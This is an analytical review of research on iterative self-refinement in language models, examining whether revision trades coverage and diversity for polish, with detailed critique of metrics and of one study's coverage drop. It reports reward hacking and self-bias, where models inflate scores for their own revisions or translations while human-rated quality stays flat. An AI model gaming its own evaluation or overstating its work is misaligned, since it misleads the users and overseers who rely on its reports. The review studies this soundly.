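# Does iterative self-refinement in language models trade diversity for polish?

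## What is iterative self-refinement, and which kinds of diversity could it reduce?

In iterative self-refinement, a large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT and Claude, writes a draft and then revises it using feedback, often for several rounds. The feedback usually comes from the same model. The model's weights, the numbers set during training, stay the same throughout, and only the text in its prompt changes between rounds.

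Revision tends to improve a text's polish, meaning its fluency, clarity, depth and style. The revised text may also make fewer points, or the same points as every other revised text. Al Azher, Guo and Alhoori (2026), in *Multi-Agent LLMs for Generating Research Limitations*, reported such a trade-off in model-written lists of scientific papers' weaknesses. Researchers usually describe this loss of variety as a loss of "diversity", but they use the word for several measurements, and one revision can raise some of them while lowering others.

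### How a model picks its words

A language model takes in text and computes a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, illustrate this with the phrase "So long and thanks for" and a toy vocabulary of four words. The model gives "all" a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08. A program then picks one word, adds it to the text and runs the model again on the longer text.

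The rule for picking matters a good deal. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable word, so the same prompt gives the same text every time, and that text tends to be generic and repetitive. Random sampling draws words in proportion to their probabilities, so "all" would come up about 44 times in 100. The trouble is that a real vocabulary has a long tail of odd words. Each is improbable, but together they turn up often enough to spoil sentences. The common remedy is a setting called temperature, written τ. The program divides the model's raw scores u by τ before it converts them into probabilities:

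p(word i) = exp(uᵢ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(uⱼ/τ)

At τ = 1 the probabilities don't change. At τ = 0.5 the probability of "all" rises from 0.44 to 0.59, and at τ = 0.1 it reaches 0.95, which is close to greedy decoding. At τ = 10 all four words have roughly equal chances.

A model could produce many different texts for any prompt, and a low temperature narrows that range before any revision takes place. Refinement could also narrow it by adding drafts and critiques to the prompt, which shifts the probabilities for the next version. The mathematics doesn't guarantee that these shifts will favour the few forms or ideas that were already most probable, but if they do, the result is mode narrowing.

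### The refinement loop

Madaan, Tandon and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Refine*, set out an early version of the loop. A single model does all the work, with a separate prompt for drafting, criticising and revising:

1. The model receives the task x and writes a draft, y₀.
2. The model receives the task and the current version, yₜ, and writes feedback on it.
3. The loop stops if it has reached a set number of rounds, or if the feedback contains a stop signal such as a score.
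4. Otherwise the model receives the task together with all versions and feedback so far, writes yₜ₊₁, and the loop returns to step 2.

A feedback round consists of one piece of feedback and the revision that follows it. Madaan and colleagues allowed at most four rounds. Their prompts contained worked examples meant to elicit feedback that points to a specific phrase and proposes a concrete change.

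In one of their examples, a user wants to play table tennis. The draft reply is that it is a great way to socialise and stay active. The feedback is that this gives no information about the sport and shows little understanding of what the user needs. The rewrite describes a fun sport that takes quick reflexes and good hand-eye coordination, and ends with a question about whether the user has played before or is looking to learn. This reply is plainly better, and across seven tasks refined outputs scored about 20 percentage points higher on average than single-pass ones. But the basic loop has no step that checks the rewrite against the draft for lost content.

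How much history the loop keeps affects whether lost content can return. Madaan and colleagues first describe a revision prompt that holds the task, the latest version and its feedback. In step 4, they replace it with one that holds the full history of versions and feedback, so that the model can avoid repeating earlier mistakes. This also means a revision can restore a point that dropped out two versions ago. The feedback prompt, however, holds only the task and the latest version, so feedback can flag a missing point only if the task gives grounds to expect it.

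In *Markovian Generation Chains in Large Language Models*, Geng, Mohamed and colleagues (2026) studied loops with even less memory. Each call to the model contained a fixed instruction and the previous output, but not the original text. In one experiment, models rephrased a sentence 50 times. Under greedy decoding, the small model Qwen2.5-7B kept alternating between "We begin with a prologue" and "We start with a prologue". This change is harmless, but if a loop of this type drops a fact, no later prompt contains it, and the model can restore it only by guessing.

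### Where the feedback comes from

*Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (Yang, Xerri and colleagues, 2026) sorts refinement methods by their source of feedback. In Self-Refine, the model that wrote the draft also gives the feedback. Other methods use a second model as a critic, for instance to judge whether a text matches a particular person's tone and vocabulary. Software can also provide feedback. For example, a unit test can show that code fails on a certain input, and a search engine can find a page that contradicts a claim. In ordinary use, the feedback often comes from a user, who complains that an email is too long or that the answer missed the question.

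These cases differ in whether the feedback contains information that the model did not have. A failed test or a user's complaint does, which makes it external feedback. A model's critique of its own draft may bring out information that the draft left unused, but it cannot add facts from outside. A second model's critique is harder to classify. Yang and colleagues count it as external, but a critic with similar training and the same documents in its prompt may have little to add.

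Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, give a good reason to keep sources of feedback separate, because gains from external feedback do not show that a model can find and fix its own mistakes. They had five models revise answers without outside help. For some tasks the model received its old answer and a request to revise it; for others it first wrote an explicit critique. On a task that asked for true-or-false values that satisfy a logical formula, which is hard to solve but easy to check, revision turned a correct answer into a wrong one on at most 2.1% of problems. The figure went as high as 13.25% on two benchmarks of reasoning and expert knowledge. Self-feedback thus seems safer where the model can check an answer against explicit conditions. Essays and reports seldom offer such conditions, and Stav and colleagues did not test long-form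 writing.

### Breadth and coverage

Breadth is the number of distinct points in one output. A human rater or an LLM judge (a language model used as a rater) measures it by splitting the text into points, merging repeats and counting what remains. The count doesn't reflect the quality of the points, so padding can raise it.

Coverage requires a reference list of points that a good output ought to contain. Al Azher and colleagues pair every reference point with every point in the output and have an LLM judge decide, pair by pair, whether the two are similar. A reference point counts as covered if at least one output point matches it:

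coverage = covered reference points / all reference points

On a sample of 100 pairs, the judge's agreement scores with two human annotators were 0.98 and 0.95. Coverage is also called recall. Its counterpart, precision, is the share of the output's points that match something on the reference list. *Mind the Gap* (2025) uses recall to measure diversity and precision to measure quality, but it computes both from numerical representations of whole texts rather than from lists of points.

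Suppose a reference list has 10 points. A model writes a draft of 12 points, then revises it down to 7, and no two points in the same version match the same item on the list.

| | Draft | Revision |
|---|---|---|
| Points in the output (breadth) | 12 | 7 |
| Points that match the reference list | 7 | 5 |
| Coverage | 70% | 50% |
| Precision | 58% | 71% |

This revision raises precision but lowers coverage, so whether it counts as an improvement depends on which one is scored. Part of the loss in coverage occurs because a shorter list has fewer chances to match anything. Deleting five of the draft's points at random would keep about four of the seven matches on average, which would put coverage at 41% and leave precision near 58%. The revision in the example did better than random deletion, but it still has lower coverage than the draft.

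Precision has another weakness, which led Al Azher and colleagues to prefer coverage as their main score. A reference list of a paper's weaknesses is never complete, so a sound criticism that no author or reviewer wrote down counts as an error. In the example, five of the draft's 12 points match nothing on the list. If three of those five were sound, 10 of the 12 points were good, or 83%. If the revision dropped those three and its own two unmatched points are both wrong, only 71% of its points are good. Measured precision would then have risen from 58% to 71% while the true share of good points fell from 83% to 71%. Coverage is the same with or without the three unlisted points, so including them doesn't lower the draft's score, but the score also doesn't reflect their loss in the revision.

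### Output diversity and change along a chain

Output diversity is how much the texts in a set differ from one another. The set might be ten answers to one prompt, or essays by ten people who all used the same model. Diversity among answers to one prompt depends partly on the sampling temperature. With greedy decoding, repeated runs of the prompt give identical texts, so revision has no diversity among them to reduce.

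The simplest measure counts distinct n-grams, which are short sequences of words, to measure variety of wording. To measure variety of meaning, researchers convert each text into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. They then subtract the average similarity between pairs from 1. But Al Azher and colleagues point out that a statement that a model is effective can have a very similar embedding to a statement that it is ineffective.

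An average over pairs also hides how many different ideas a set contains. For this reason *Creative Generation via Multi-Agent Debate* (2026) uses the Vendi Score, which estimates an effective number of distinct outputs. For K outputs, one takes the K × K table of pairwise similarities, divides it by K, finds its eigenvalues λ and computes

Vendi Score = exp(−Σ λᵢ log λᵢ)

*Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) explains that the Vendi Score of K outputs is 1 when they are all identical and K when they are all fully dissimilar. Take two sets of four outputs. In the first set, two outputs are copies of one idea and the other two are copies of an unrelated idea. In the second, all four outputs differ, and every pair has a similarity of one third. The average distance between outputs is 0.67 in both sets, but the Vendi Score is 2 for the first and about 3.5 for the second.

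A more direct method is to sort the outputs into groups and count the groups. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026) includes one such score, from the benchmark NoveltyBench, which uses a classifier trained on human judgements to test whether two outputs are functionally equivalent.

Change along a chain is how much a single text changes over successive rewrites. Each version can be compared with the previous one or with the original draft. Geng and colleagues make both comparisons and also count the distinct sentences that appear over 50 rewrites. Sampling produced many more distinct sentences than greedy decoding did, and their analysis shows that repeated rewriting can raise or lower diversity, depending on the temperature and the starting sentence. *Multi-LLM Systems Exhibit Robust Semantic Collapse* (2026) measures displacement from the starting text separately from diversity among texts,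 because a text's distance from its starting point is not a measure of variety.

These quantities can move in opposite directions. If ten people each have a model revise an answer to the same question, and every revision adds the same three missing points, each answer gains breadth and coverage, but the ten answers become more alike. If each revision instead cuts the answer down to a different handful of points, coverage falls in every answer, but the answers may differ more than before and may together still contain the whole reference list. All ten final answers may also differ greatly from their drafts but be nearly identical to each other, in which case revision has changed the text a lot but left little output diversity.

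### Revision and training

A different procedure, often called self-improvement, also feeds a model's outputs back to it. The model samples many answers to each question, a program checks which are correct, and further training on the results changes the model's weights. Wu, Li and Liu (2025), in *Progress or Regress?*, found that repeated rounds made single answers more accurate but sampled solutions less varied in wording, meaning and the equations used. Qin, Liu and Liu (2025), in *DIVE*, saw the same decline in variety when they ran the standard form of the procedure on mathematics problems. These results are not evidence that revising a text reduces diversity, because the training changes how the model answers every later prompt and revision does not.

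## How much does refinement improve a text, and who says so?

Madaan and colleagues reported an average gain of about 20 percentage points for Self-Refine, but this average mixes several kinds of score. In mathematics, the score is the share of problems solved. In constrained generation, where a model has to fit 20 to 30 given words into a sentence, it is coverage of those words. For dialogue replies, it is the share of comparisons won, so GPT-4's 49-point gain means that refined replies won 74.6% of comparisons and drafts won 25.4%. This score doesn't measure how much better the refined replies were.

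### Self-Refine's gains by task and by round

Refinement barely improved scores in mathematics. GPT-4 went from 92.9% to 93.1%, and ChatGPT from 74.8% to 75.0%. On 94% of the problems, ChatGPT's feedback was that everything looked good, which gave the revision step nothing to fix. In constrained generation, GPT-4's score rose from 15% to 45%, so refinement can increase coverage of the required words. In that task, the feedback step could check the sentence against a list and name each missing word.

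Madaan and colleagues also gave scores by round for three tasks, averaged over three models:

| Task | Draft | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Share of gain from round 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code optimisation | 22.0 | 27.0 | 27.9 | 28.8 | 74% |
| Constrained generation | 29.0 | 40.3 | 46.7 | 49.7 | 55% |
| Sentiment reversal | 33.9 | 34.9 | 36.1 | 36.8 | 34% |

Round one produced most of the gain in the first two tasks. In sentiment reversal, which means rewriting a review to express the opposite opinion, round two added slightly more than round one, though the total gain was under three points. Acronyms didn't improve steadily. For one title, successive versions scored 11, 17, 12 and 17 out of 25. The second version scored higher because it was easier to pronounce and spell, and the third lost those improvements.

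The human judges in these experiments were the researchers themselves. They compared 150 pairs of unlabelled outputs per task and preferred the refined version by 75% to 21% for reviews, 48% to 20% for dialogue and 45% to 12% for acronyms, with the rest ties. Hiding the labels reduces bias, but people who built a method may still recognise its style. The researchers also used GPT-4 as a judge and reported 68% to 82% agreement with the human judges, depending on the task. When ChatGPT wrote four independent drafts, people still preferred the refined output to all four, which suggests that the gains don't come just from giving the model more attempts.

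### Self-bias

Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Pride and Prejudice*, measured how far models overrate their own work. They ran six models on translation, constrained generation and mathematics, for up to ten rounds. In translation, each minor error costs one point and each major error five, down to a floor of −25. Self-bias is the average difference between the model's score for its own output, θ̂, and the true score, θ:

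Bias = (1/n) Σᵢ (E[θ̂ᵢ] − θᵢ)

A positive value means that the model overrates itself. But overrating and underrating can cancel out in an average, so the team added a second measure, distance skewness. With xᵢ as the scoring error on output i, and sums over all pairs of outputs, it is

dSkew = 1 − Σ|xᵢ − xⱼ| / Σ|xᵢ + xⱼ|

Distance skewness is 0 when the errors are symmetric around zero, and 1 when the model overrates every output by the same amount. If a model overrates one translation by nine points and underrates three others by three points each, its bias is 0 but its distance skewness is 0.33.

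For most translations, the "true" score came from BLEURT, a trained metric that compares a translation with a human-written reference. By this measure, self-bias grew over the rounds. A graduate student then checked 50 examples of Yoruba-to-English translation for each of three models:

| Model | Student's score, draft | Student's score, after 10 rounds | Model's own score, draft | Model's own score, after 10 rounds |
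|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | −15.0 | −15.1 | −6.9 | −0.5 |
| GPT-3.5 | −22.2 | −21.9 | −2.6 | 0.0 |
| Gemini | −17.3 | −18.3 | −8.9 | −0.7 |

By their own scores, the models had removed nearly every error. The student found no real improvement.

In one example of this, the source sentence is about mice that used to be diabetic and no longer are. GPT-4's draft instead described four rats that had been free of diabetes and then developed it. Two revisions changed "At this point" to "Currently" and then "Presently", and "he added" to "he clarified" and then "he elaborated", but left the medical claim backwards. The human score went from −11 to −12 and back to −11, while GPT-4's own score rose from −11 to a perfect 0.

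The design of the loop explains part of the growth. It accepted a rewrite only if the model scored it above the previous version, so the score could never fall, and a rewrite could be accepted because the model had missed its errors. Bias also grew without any revision. When LLaMA2-7B used its own scores to pick the best of several independent translations, its bias rose from 8.75 with one candidate to 20.9 with 32. Selecting by a faulty score favours outputs that the score overrates. This is a problem for the common advice to have a model check each rewrite before accepting it. *Refine-n-Judge* (2025) reported that a loop with such a check beat one without it in up to 72.5% of comparisons, but GPT-4 judged those comparisons.

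A preference for familiar style seems to add to the effect. Xu and colleagues took 100 translations from a separate translation system and asked three models to paraphrase them, without asking for improvements. The paraphrases scored worse on BLEURT, yet all three models overrated them and judged them more leniently than the originals, which GPT-4 and Gemini had underrated.

Fluency and understandability did rise steadily over the ten rounds for GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Gemini, while translation quality stayed flat. This fits the idea that refinement mainly adds polish, although fluency was measured with UniEval, another trained metric. The models could also fix substance when shown where the errors were. When an external tool with access to the reference marked the location, type and severity of each error, GPT-4 translated the part about the mice correctly within two revisions, and the human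 score rose from −11 to −1.

### Essays that only the model thought were improving

Essays, unlike translations, have no reference text to check against. Pan, He and colleagues (2024), in *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement*, started from 23 college application essays by human writers. GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 revised the essays and scored them for five rounds, using a rubric that covered conventions (grammar and punctuation), depth, detail and style. Twenty-three human annotators with a background in the humanities used the same rubric, with three assigned to each essay. No annotator saw two versions of the same essay, which kept the ratings independent but meant that none of them could notice if a revision had dropped something.

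With GPT-3.5, the model's scores rose and then levelled off well above the human scores. Human scores for depth, detail and style stopped rising after one round or fell in the last few. Conventions was the only item on which both model and human scores kept rising. The gap between the two was smaller with GPT-4.

Pan and colleagues also had the same model score each essay without the earlier drafts and feedback. Those scores stayed close to the human ones, so a general weakness in GPT-3.5's judgement can't explain the whole gap. The gap also became statistically insignificant when the model was given different amounts of history as author and as judge, even though it then had more context in one role than in the shortest shared setting. They propose that a shared history leads the model to misread the rubric in the same way in both roles.

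A sample essay in the paper, about a student who learns to lead a choral speaking team, gives a sense of what the judge rewarded. The seed essay already ends with the lesson that a leader should inspire and not force. The second revision added two sentences that repeat this lesson in more abstract terms, and the judge's mark for depth rose from 7 to 9. The third revision left the text unchanged, but the mark for detail fell from 9 to 7, so at least some of the change in these scores is noise.

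### Revising with and without a user's complaint

Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, had models revise the same answer with and without a user's complaint in the prompt. They took 500 hard questions, mostly on programming, mathematics and logic, with answers from OpenAI's model o3. They then used Gemini 3 Flash to introduce four kinds of error into these answers by reversing cause and effect, deleting a crucial detail, swapping a name or number, or inverting a logical condition. This gave 2,000 faulty answers, each with a short simulated complaint that explained the fix. They also added 1,000 examples of complaints from real conversations.

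Gemini 3 Flash and the smaller Qwen3-8B wrote the revisions. Gemini 3.1 Pro read the complaint and judged whether a revision had fixed the issue. It also chose the better of the two revisions without seeing the complaint.

| Reviser and data | Fixed without feedback | Fixed with feedback | Judge preferred revision without feedback | Judge preferred revision with feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash, planted errors | 86.3% | 95.6% | 37.8% | 27.2% |
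| Qwen3-8B, planted errors | 49.2% | 80.8% | 34.3% | 51.2% |
| Gemini 3 Flash, real complaints | 70% | 89% | 55.4% | 32.5% |
| Qwen3-8B, real complaints | 26% | 53% | 51.8% | 35.0% |

In three of the four rows, the judge favoured the revisions that fixed fewer issues. That could be reasonable if both revisions fixed the issue and the one without feedback was better written. So the team looked only at cases where the revision with feedback fixed the issue and the other did not. For Gemini 3 Flash, the judge chose the corrected answer in just 54.6% of these cases when the errors were planted, and in 34.0% when the complaints were real.

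Feedback also raised the share of edits that changed facts, completeness or logic, while more of the edits made without it changed tone, concision or formatting. A model sorted the edits into these types.

A two-step experiment tested whether an answer could have both general polish and a specific correction. The team took answers that Gemini 3 Flash had revised without feedback, leaving the issue unfixed, and had it revise them again. When the second revision used feedback about the issue, the judge preferred the result to the once-revised answer by 51.0% to 37.6%. But the judge preferred answers revised twice without feedback to those given feedback in the second round, by 57.3% to 28.9%. In the 123 cases where only the version with feedback had fixed the issue, the extra general polish still outweighed the correction, and the judge chose the corrected version only 34.2% of the time.

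Human annotators agreed well with the judge about which planted errors had been fixed (a kappa of 0.81, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement), but poorly for real complaints (0.24). Nobody checked the judge's choices between pairs of revisions, because the annotators found the long technical answers too hard to compare. The judge's preference for style is therefore an inference, though the two-step result makes it plausible.

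### What a model judge can establish

The judge in this experiment could detect most of the planted errors. When an original answer and its corrupted copy differed in almost nothing but the error, it chose the original at least 96.6% of the time. It was much less reliable when the two answers also differed in wording and structure. The errors that survived revision may also have been harder to detect. Don-Yehiya and colleagues argue that models misjudge the same problems they cannot fix. When Gemini 3 Flash judged Qwen's revisions, it was right in 87.7% of cases where it could fix the error unaided and in 72.2% of cases where it had needed feedback. This difference supports their argument, but some errors may be harder for every model.

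A model judge is useful for specific questions, such as whether a revision fixed a named fault, but its overall preference is weaker evidence. If the writing model tends to produce a certain kind of closing paragraph and the judge scores that kind higher, a better score may only mean that the revision added one.

In *Vibe Patenting*, Koike-Akino, Blaykhman and colleagues (2026) had a model revise patent drafts for four rounds, either with a model judge's report or with a plain request to improve the draft. In the model's fastest mode, the judge's score rose from 5.43 to 6.71 out of 10 with the reports and to 6.33 without them, so the plain request produced about 70% of the gain made with the reports. The remaining gain is hard to interpret because the judge that wrote the reports also gave the scores. The amount of improvement also varied between aspects of the same document.

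A patent attorney independently scored 22 of the drafts. The judge's scores correlated strongly with the attorney's for figures (0.83) and fairly well for technical disclosure (0.62), but hardly at all for the strength of the legal claims (0.10). Overall, the judge scored drafts 1.85 points higher than the attorney did. The sample is small and only one attorney scored it, but the results give little reason to trust the judge on claims, which define what a patent protects.

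Using a different model as the judge removes the most obvious conflict of interest. In *Do Language Models Converge to Themselves?* (2026), Gemini 3.5 Flash scored abstracts that GPT-5.5 had revised. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026) kept its grader separate from the models that gave feedback, and one revision raised scores on medical questions in all eight settings, by 1.1 to 22.8 points. However, the feedback models were given a scoring rubric for each question. Different models may also have similar preferences. *AI-Slop to AI-Polish?* (2025) found that leading models of the time were close to chance at picking the better of two pieces of writing. A model trained on expert editors' changes agreed with experts 66% of the time.

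### What human readers preferred

Human raters are outside the refinement loop, and their preferences in recent studies suggest that part of the improvement is real. In *APRES*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had a model rewrite scientific papers to score higher on a rubric that predicts citations, with instructions to leave the results unchanged. Human experts preferred the rewritten paper 79% of the time.

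In *Pairing Expert Critique with LLM-Driven Refinement*, Ling, Admassu and Rosenthal (2026) tested refinement on 50 model-written briefs about companies, each the clear favourite among three candidates in an earlier survey of finance professionals. A model produced two revisions of each brief, one using the professionals' written critiques and one by comparing the winning brief with the two losers and inferring what to improve. Another 100 professionals then rated all three versions without knowing which was which. The originals averaged 6.87 out of 10, the critique-based revisions 7.33 and the comparison-based revisions 7.29. Both gains were statistically significant but modest, and the original was still the top-rated version for 18 of the 50 briefs. Both methods also drew on human judgements, so the results don't show what a model can do with its own feedback alone.

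Weak briefs gained up to four points, while briefs that started at 9 or 10 lost 2.2 on average. Ling and colleagues attribute the drop to needless restructuring, which made good briefs less specific. That may be right, but chance would produce a similar pattern. Each brief had only about ten ratings, and individual ratings had a standard deviation of about two points. Some originals would have scored 9 or 10 partly by luck, and their revisions would then tend to score lower even if the model had changed nothing important. Having a second panel rate the same originals would show how much of the drop came from the revisions.

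## What happened to coverage in the study that reported the trade-off?

Someone who rates a revised text usually can't tell what an earlier version contained. Al Azher and colleagues avoided this problem by checking model-written lists of papers' weaknesses against a reference list. When Llama 3 8B, a small open model from Meta, wrote the lists, a single prompt with no feedback or division of labour covered 62.04% of the reference points. A system that divided the work covered 66.45% without feedback and 53.83% with it, so feedback lowered coverage by more than the rest of the system had raised it.

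### The reference lists and the agents

The study used 2,700 papers from NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, and their public peer reviews. GPT-4o mini, a small commercial model from OpenAI, extracted the weaknesses the authors admitted (6 or 7 per paper on average) and those the reviewers raised (another 10 to 12), then merged duplicates. This gave 51,300 reference points, or 19 per paper. The total may be an estimate rather than an exact count, because the top ends of the two ranges also add up to 19 before any merging.

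Three graduate students checked 500 samples and found no sign that GPT-4o mini had invented points, but its selection of points was less reliable. *BAGELS* (Al Azher, Mokarrama and colleagues, 2025), an earlier paper from the same group, compared a similar extraction procedure with human work on 100 NeurIPS papers and reported 69% precision and 84% recall, so nearly a third of what the procedure extracted was not in the human version. This noise affects the lists both with and without feedback, so it is unlikely to explain the drop in coverage, but it makes the absolute percentages less meaningful.

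To write the lists, Al Azher and colleagues divided the work among several "agents", which are copies of one model with different prompts. Each agent received the paper without its limitations section:

- The extractor collects weaknesses that the authors admit elsewhere in the paper, word for word.
- The analyzer infers weaknesses that the authors don't mention, such as a small sample or a missing control.
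- The reviewer writes what an outside peer reviewer might object to, such as data that nobody else can obtain.
- The citation agent also reads passages from papers that the study cites or that cite it, and looks for weaknesses by comparison.

Llama did best with the first three agents, and GPT-4o mini with all four.

A judge then gives each agent's list a score from 0 to 10 for depth, originality, actionability (whether researchers could address the weaknesses) and topic coverage. If the average is below 8, the agent must write its list again. The new request contains the original prompt, the paper and the judge's comments on what was good, what was wrong and how to improve the list. Al Azher and colleagues don't list the agent's previous answer as part of this request. Finally, a master agent merges all the lists into one and removes overlapping points.

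GPT-4o mini was the judge in every run, including those where Llama wrote the lists. The Llama result therefore describes a small model following another model's critique rather than its own.

### A shorter list would give the same numbers

The coverage figures are averages over all papers, and a reference point counts as covered if it has at least one match. With 19 reference points per paper, the drop from 66.45% to 53.83% means an average list covered 12.6 points without feedback and 10.2 with it.

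Meanwhile, the match rate of the generated points rose from 36.59% to 44.77%. In *BAGELS*, Al Azher and colleagues define the match rate as the share of generated points that match at least one reference point, so it measures precision.

The 2026 study doesn't give the lengths of the lists, but the two scores allow a rough estimate. If every covered reference point matches exactly one generated point, then

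list length = covered reference points / match rate

| | Without feedback | With feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | 66.45% | 53.83% |
| Match rate | 36.59% | 44.77% |
| Covered reference points, out of 19 | 12.6 | 10.2 |
| Estimated points in the list | 34.5 | 22.8 |
| Estimated points with no match | 21.9 | 12.6 |

On this estimate, the list lost around 12 points, about a third of its length, and only two or three of them matched anything in the reference list. Deleting the same number at random would have reduced coverage to 44%, so the list with feedback covered more than a randomly cut list would have. The harmonic mean of coverage and match rate, a standard way to combine recall and precision, rose slightly, from 0.47 to 0.49. How bad the loss was depends on the nine or so unmatched points that disappeared. Some may have been padding, and others may have been sound criticisms that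 no author or reviewer had written down.

The assumption of one-to-one matching is questionable, though. In one example in *BAGELS*, a generated point about word forms missing from dictionaries matched two reference points, one about the restricted range of words a method could handle and one about its dependence on bilingual dictionaries. In another, two generated points matched the same reference point.

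If the list had stayed at 34.5 points after feedback, a match rate of 44.77% would mean that about 15 points matched a reference point, but together they covered only about 10 reference points. The model would then have been repeating itself, so the content would have narrowed even without the list getting shorter. Al Azher and colleagues attribute the loss to "reduced diversity and quantity", so the lists probably did get shorter, but we can't tell from the published scores how much diversity and quantity each fell.

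In *BAGELS*, Al Azher and colleagues had GPT-4o mini list weaknesses with and without passages retrieved from other papers. Retrieval raised coverage from 45.69% to 61.76% and lowered the match rate from 76.27% to 59.18%. The experiment involved no feedback, so something other than feedback can also move the two scores in opposite directions. The formula above implies that retrieval made the lists 74% longer, but the paper reports that outputs with retrieval had fewer sentences. Both could be true, since fewer sentences can hold more points, but the estimate can't replace an actual count.

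The judge's mistakes can also raise the coverage of longer lists, even if the extra points are worthless. Comparing a list of 34 points with 19 reference points takes 646 comparisons, and *BAGELS* has the judge check only whether two points have similar topics or limitations. Suppose the judge wrongly accepts 1% of unrelated pairs, and these errors are independent. A reference point that the model missed entirely would then have a 29% chance of being counted as covered by a list of 34 points, and a 21% chance with a list of 23.

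The coverage figure depends on how the judge compares the lists. When the judge saw both complete lists at once and gave a single overall score, coverage for Llama's three-agent lists was 30.06%, less than half the figure from pairwise comparisons. Al Azher and colleagues didn't report this overall score for the lists written with feedback, so it can't confirm the drop.

The study also reported no error bars or results from repeated runs. Even so, luck in the choice of papers is unlikely to explain the drop. A score between 0 and 100 can't have a standard deviation above about 50, so an average over 2,700 papers has a standard error of at most about one point. If both runs used all the papers, a fall of 12.6 points is far too large to be sampling noise. The drop is probably real for this model and these prompts, but its cause remains uncertain.

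### Feedback, truncation or merging?

Al Azher and colleagues explain the loss by arguing that feedback leads the model to refine points it has already made instead of looking for new ones.

The judge's prompt makes this plausible. It has slots for the agents' lists but none for the paper, although it includes an instruction to check the paper with tools if needed. A critic that sees only a list can identify a vague point but has little basis for naming a weakness the list missed. Topic coverage also makes up only 30% of the judge's overall score, and the other criteria reward better individual points.

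But this explanation is incomplete, because coverage would stay the same if a model only refined its old points and found no new ones. Coverage falls only if points disappear or change so much that they no longer match. Al Azher and colleagues didn't trace which points an agent kept, rewrote or dropped, so we can't tell from the study which happened.

The agents may have left out points because they could not see their earlier lists. If the request for a new list omits the old one, an agent has to find every weakness again, except those the judge mentioned. A loop that shows the model its previous draft would have this problem less. The study did not test a second attempt without feedback, which would have shown how much coverage changes from rewriting the list alone.

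Coverage may also have fallen partly because the criticisms became more specific. The judge marks down generic criticisms, but a generic criticism can match several reference points at once. For example, a complaint that results "may not generalise" might match separate points about a small dataset, a single language and a narrow task. If feedback turns it into a precise complaint about the dataset, it becomes more useful to a reader but matches only one of the three. Part of the measured loss would then come from lenient matching.

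Llama's short context window is another possible explanation. It holds 8,192 tokens, and Al Azher and colleagues cut off any input beyond that. The agents' prompts were long, and in the three-agent runs the input also included material from cited papers. Feedback takes up some of the same space, so it may push out parts of the paper, including experiments that an agent could otherwise have criticised.

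In the earlier *BAGELS* study, Al Azher and colleagues found that Llama's coverage fell from 61.38% to 18.01% when it received all sections of a paper instead of three, which they attributed to its context window. That comparison used only author-stated weaknesses as the reference. In the 2026 study, the same model reached 62.04% with all sections and a broader reference list, so long inputs don't always reduce coverage this much. With two such different results, it is hard to estimate how much a few hundred words of feedback would matter.

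The best clues come from runs without any feedback. Al Azher and colleagues tried several ways of extending Llama's three-agent system, and every one of them reduced coverage:

| Set-up for Llama 3 8B | Coverage | Change from three agents | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three agents | 66.45% | – | 13.27 |
| Three agents plus the single-prompt list | 58.47% | −7.98 | 14.22 |
| Four agents, citation agent sees the paper and cited papers | 56.12% | −10.33 | 15.11 |
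| **Three agents with feedback** | **53.83%** | **−12.62** | **14.02** |
| Four agents, citation agent sees only cited papers | 50.70% | −15.75 | 15.12 |
| Nine agents | 49.81% | −16.64 | 16.05 |

ROUGE-L, which measures how much wording the generated points share with the reference points they match, rose whenever coverage fell. Al Azher and colleagues describe the nine-agent lists as having fewer but more detailed points, which is nearly how they describe the lists written with feedback. So the pattern they call a trade-off also appears, more strongly, when the model gets no feedback.

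These losses are odd because adding points to a list can't undo a match, so it can't lower the list's coverage. The three-agent list covered 66.45% and the single-prompt list 62.04%, so a list that contained both should have covered at least 66.45%. The combination covered 58.47%, less than either list alone. Unless the underlying lists changed between runs, the system must have lost points while combining them.

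The same thing happened with GPT-4o mini. Coverage fell from 43.39% with the extractor alone to 30.78% with the analyzer and the master agent added. It then rose to 57.85% with the reviewer and to 64.94% with the citation agent, so extra agents don't always reduce coverage. But when Al Azher and colleagues added an agent that built a graph of the relationships described in the paper, in place of the citation agent, coverage fell from 57.85% to 14.20%. They attribute such failures to agents with too narrow a focus, but even an agent that contributes little shouldn't be able to remove what the other three have found.

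The master agent is the most likely cause of the lower coverage. It is told to produce a "cohesive, non-redundant list" and to put the most critical weaknesses first, and both goals encourage it to drop or merge points. The judge's feedback could make this worse if it pushes all three agents towards the same kind of detailed, actionable criticism, because their lists may then overlap more and give the master agent more to merge. If the agents write longer points, the combined text may also no longer fit in Llama's context window.

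Measuring the coverage of each agent's list before merging, with and without feedback, would largely settle what caused the loss. If the lists covered as much with feedback as without it, the loss would have to come from the master agent. If the lists made with feedback covered less, one could cut the lists made without feedback to the same length and see whether any difference remained. The study reports neither comparison. I can't confidently pick one cause from the numbers, but merging has the most direct evidence because it can explain the losses both with and without feedback.

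Al Azher and colleagues also use "diversity" narrowly, to mean the variety of points within one list. They didn't compare several lists for the same paper or check whether lists for different papers became more alike, so the study doesn't measure diversity across outputs.

### The judge's scores for polish

The evidence that feedback made Llama's points better, which is the other half of the trade-off, is weak. Al Azher and colleagues had a judge score the lists from Llama's agents from 1 to 5 for faithfulness to the paper, soundness and importance. Six of the nine scores fell after feedback. The largest fall was 0.08, the largest rise was 0.16, and the average change was an increase of 0.01. Llama's points matched the reference list more often after feedback and shared slightly more of its wording, but the judge didn't find them noticeably better.

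GPT-4o mini's scores changed more. The table gives them before feedback, after one round and after two, on the scale from 0 to 10:

| Agent | Depth | Originality | Actionability | Topic coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extractor | 6.17 → 6.82 → 7.46 | 5.33 → 6.03 → 6.48 | 7.13 → 7.73 → 8.30 | 7.25 → 7.32 → 7.78 |
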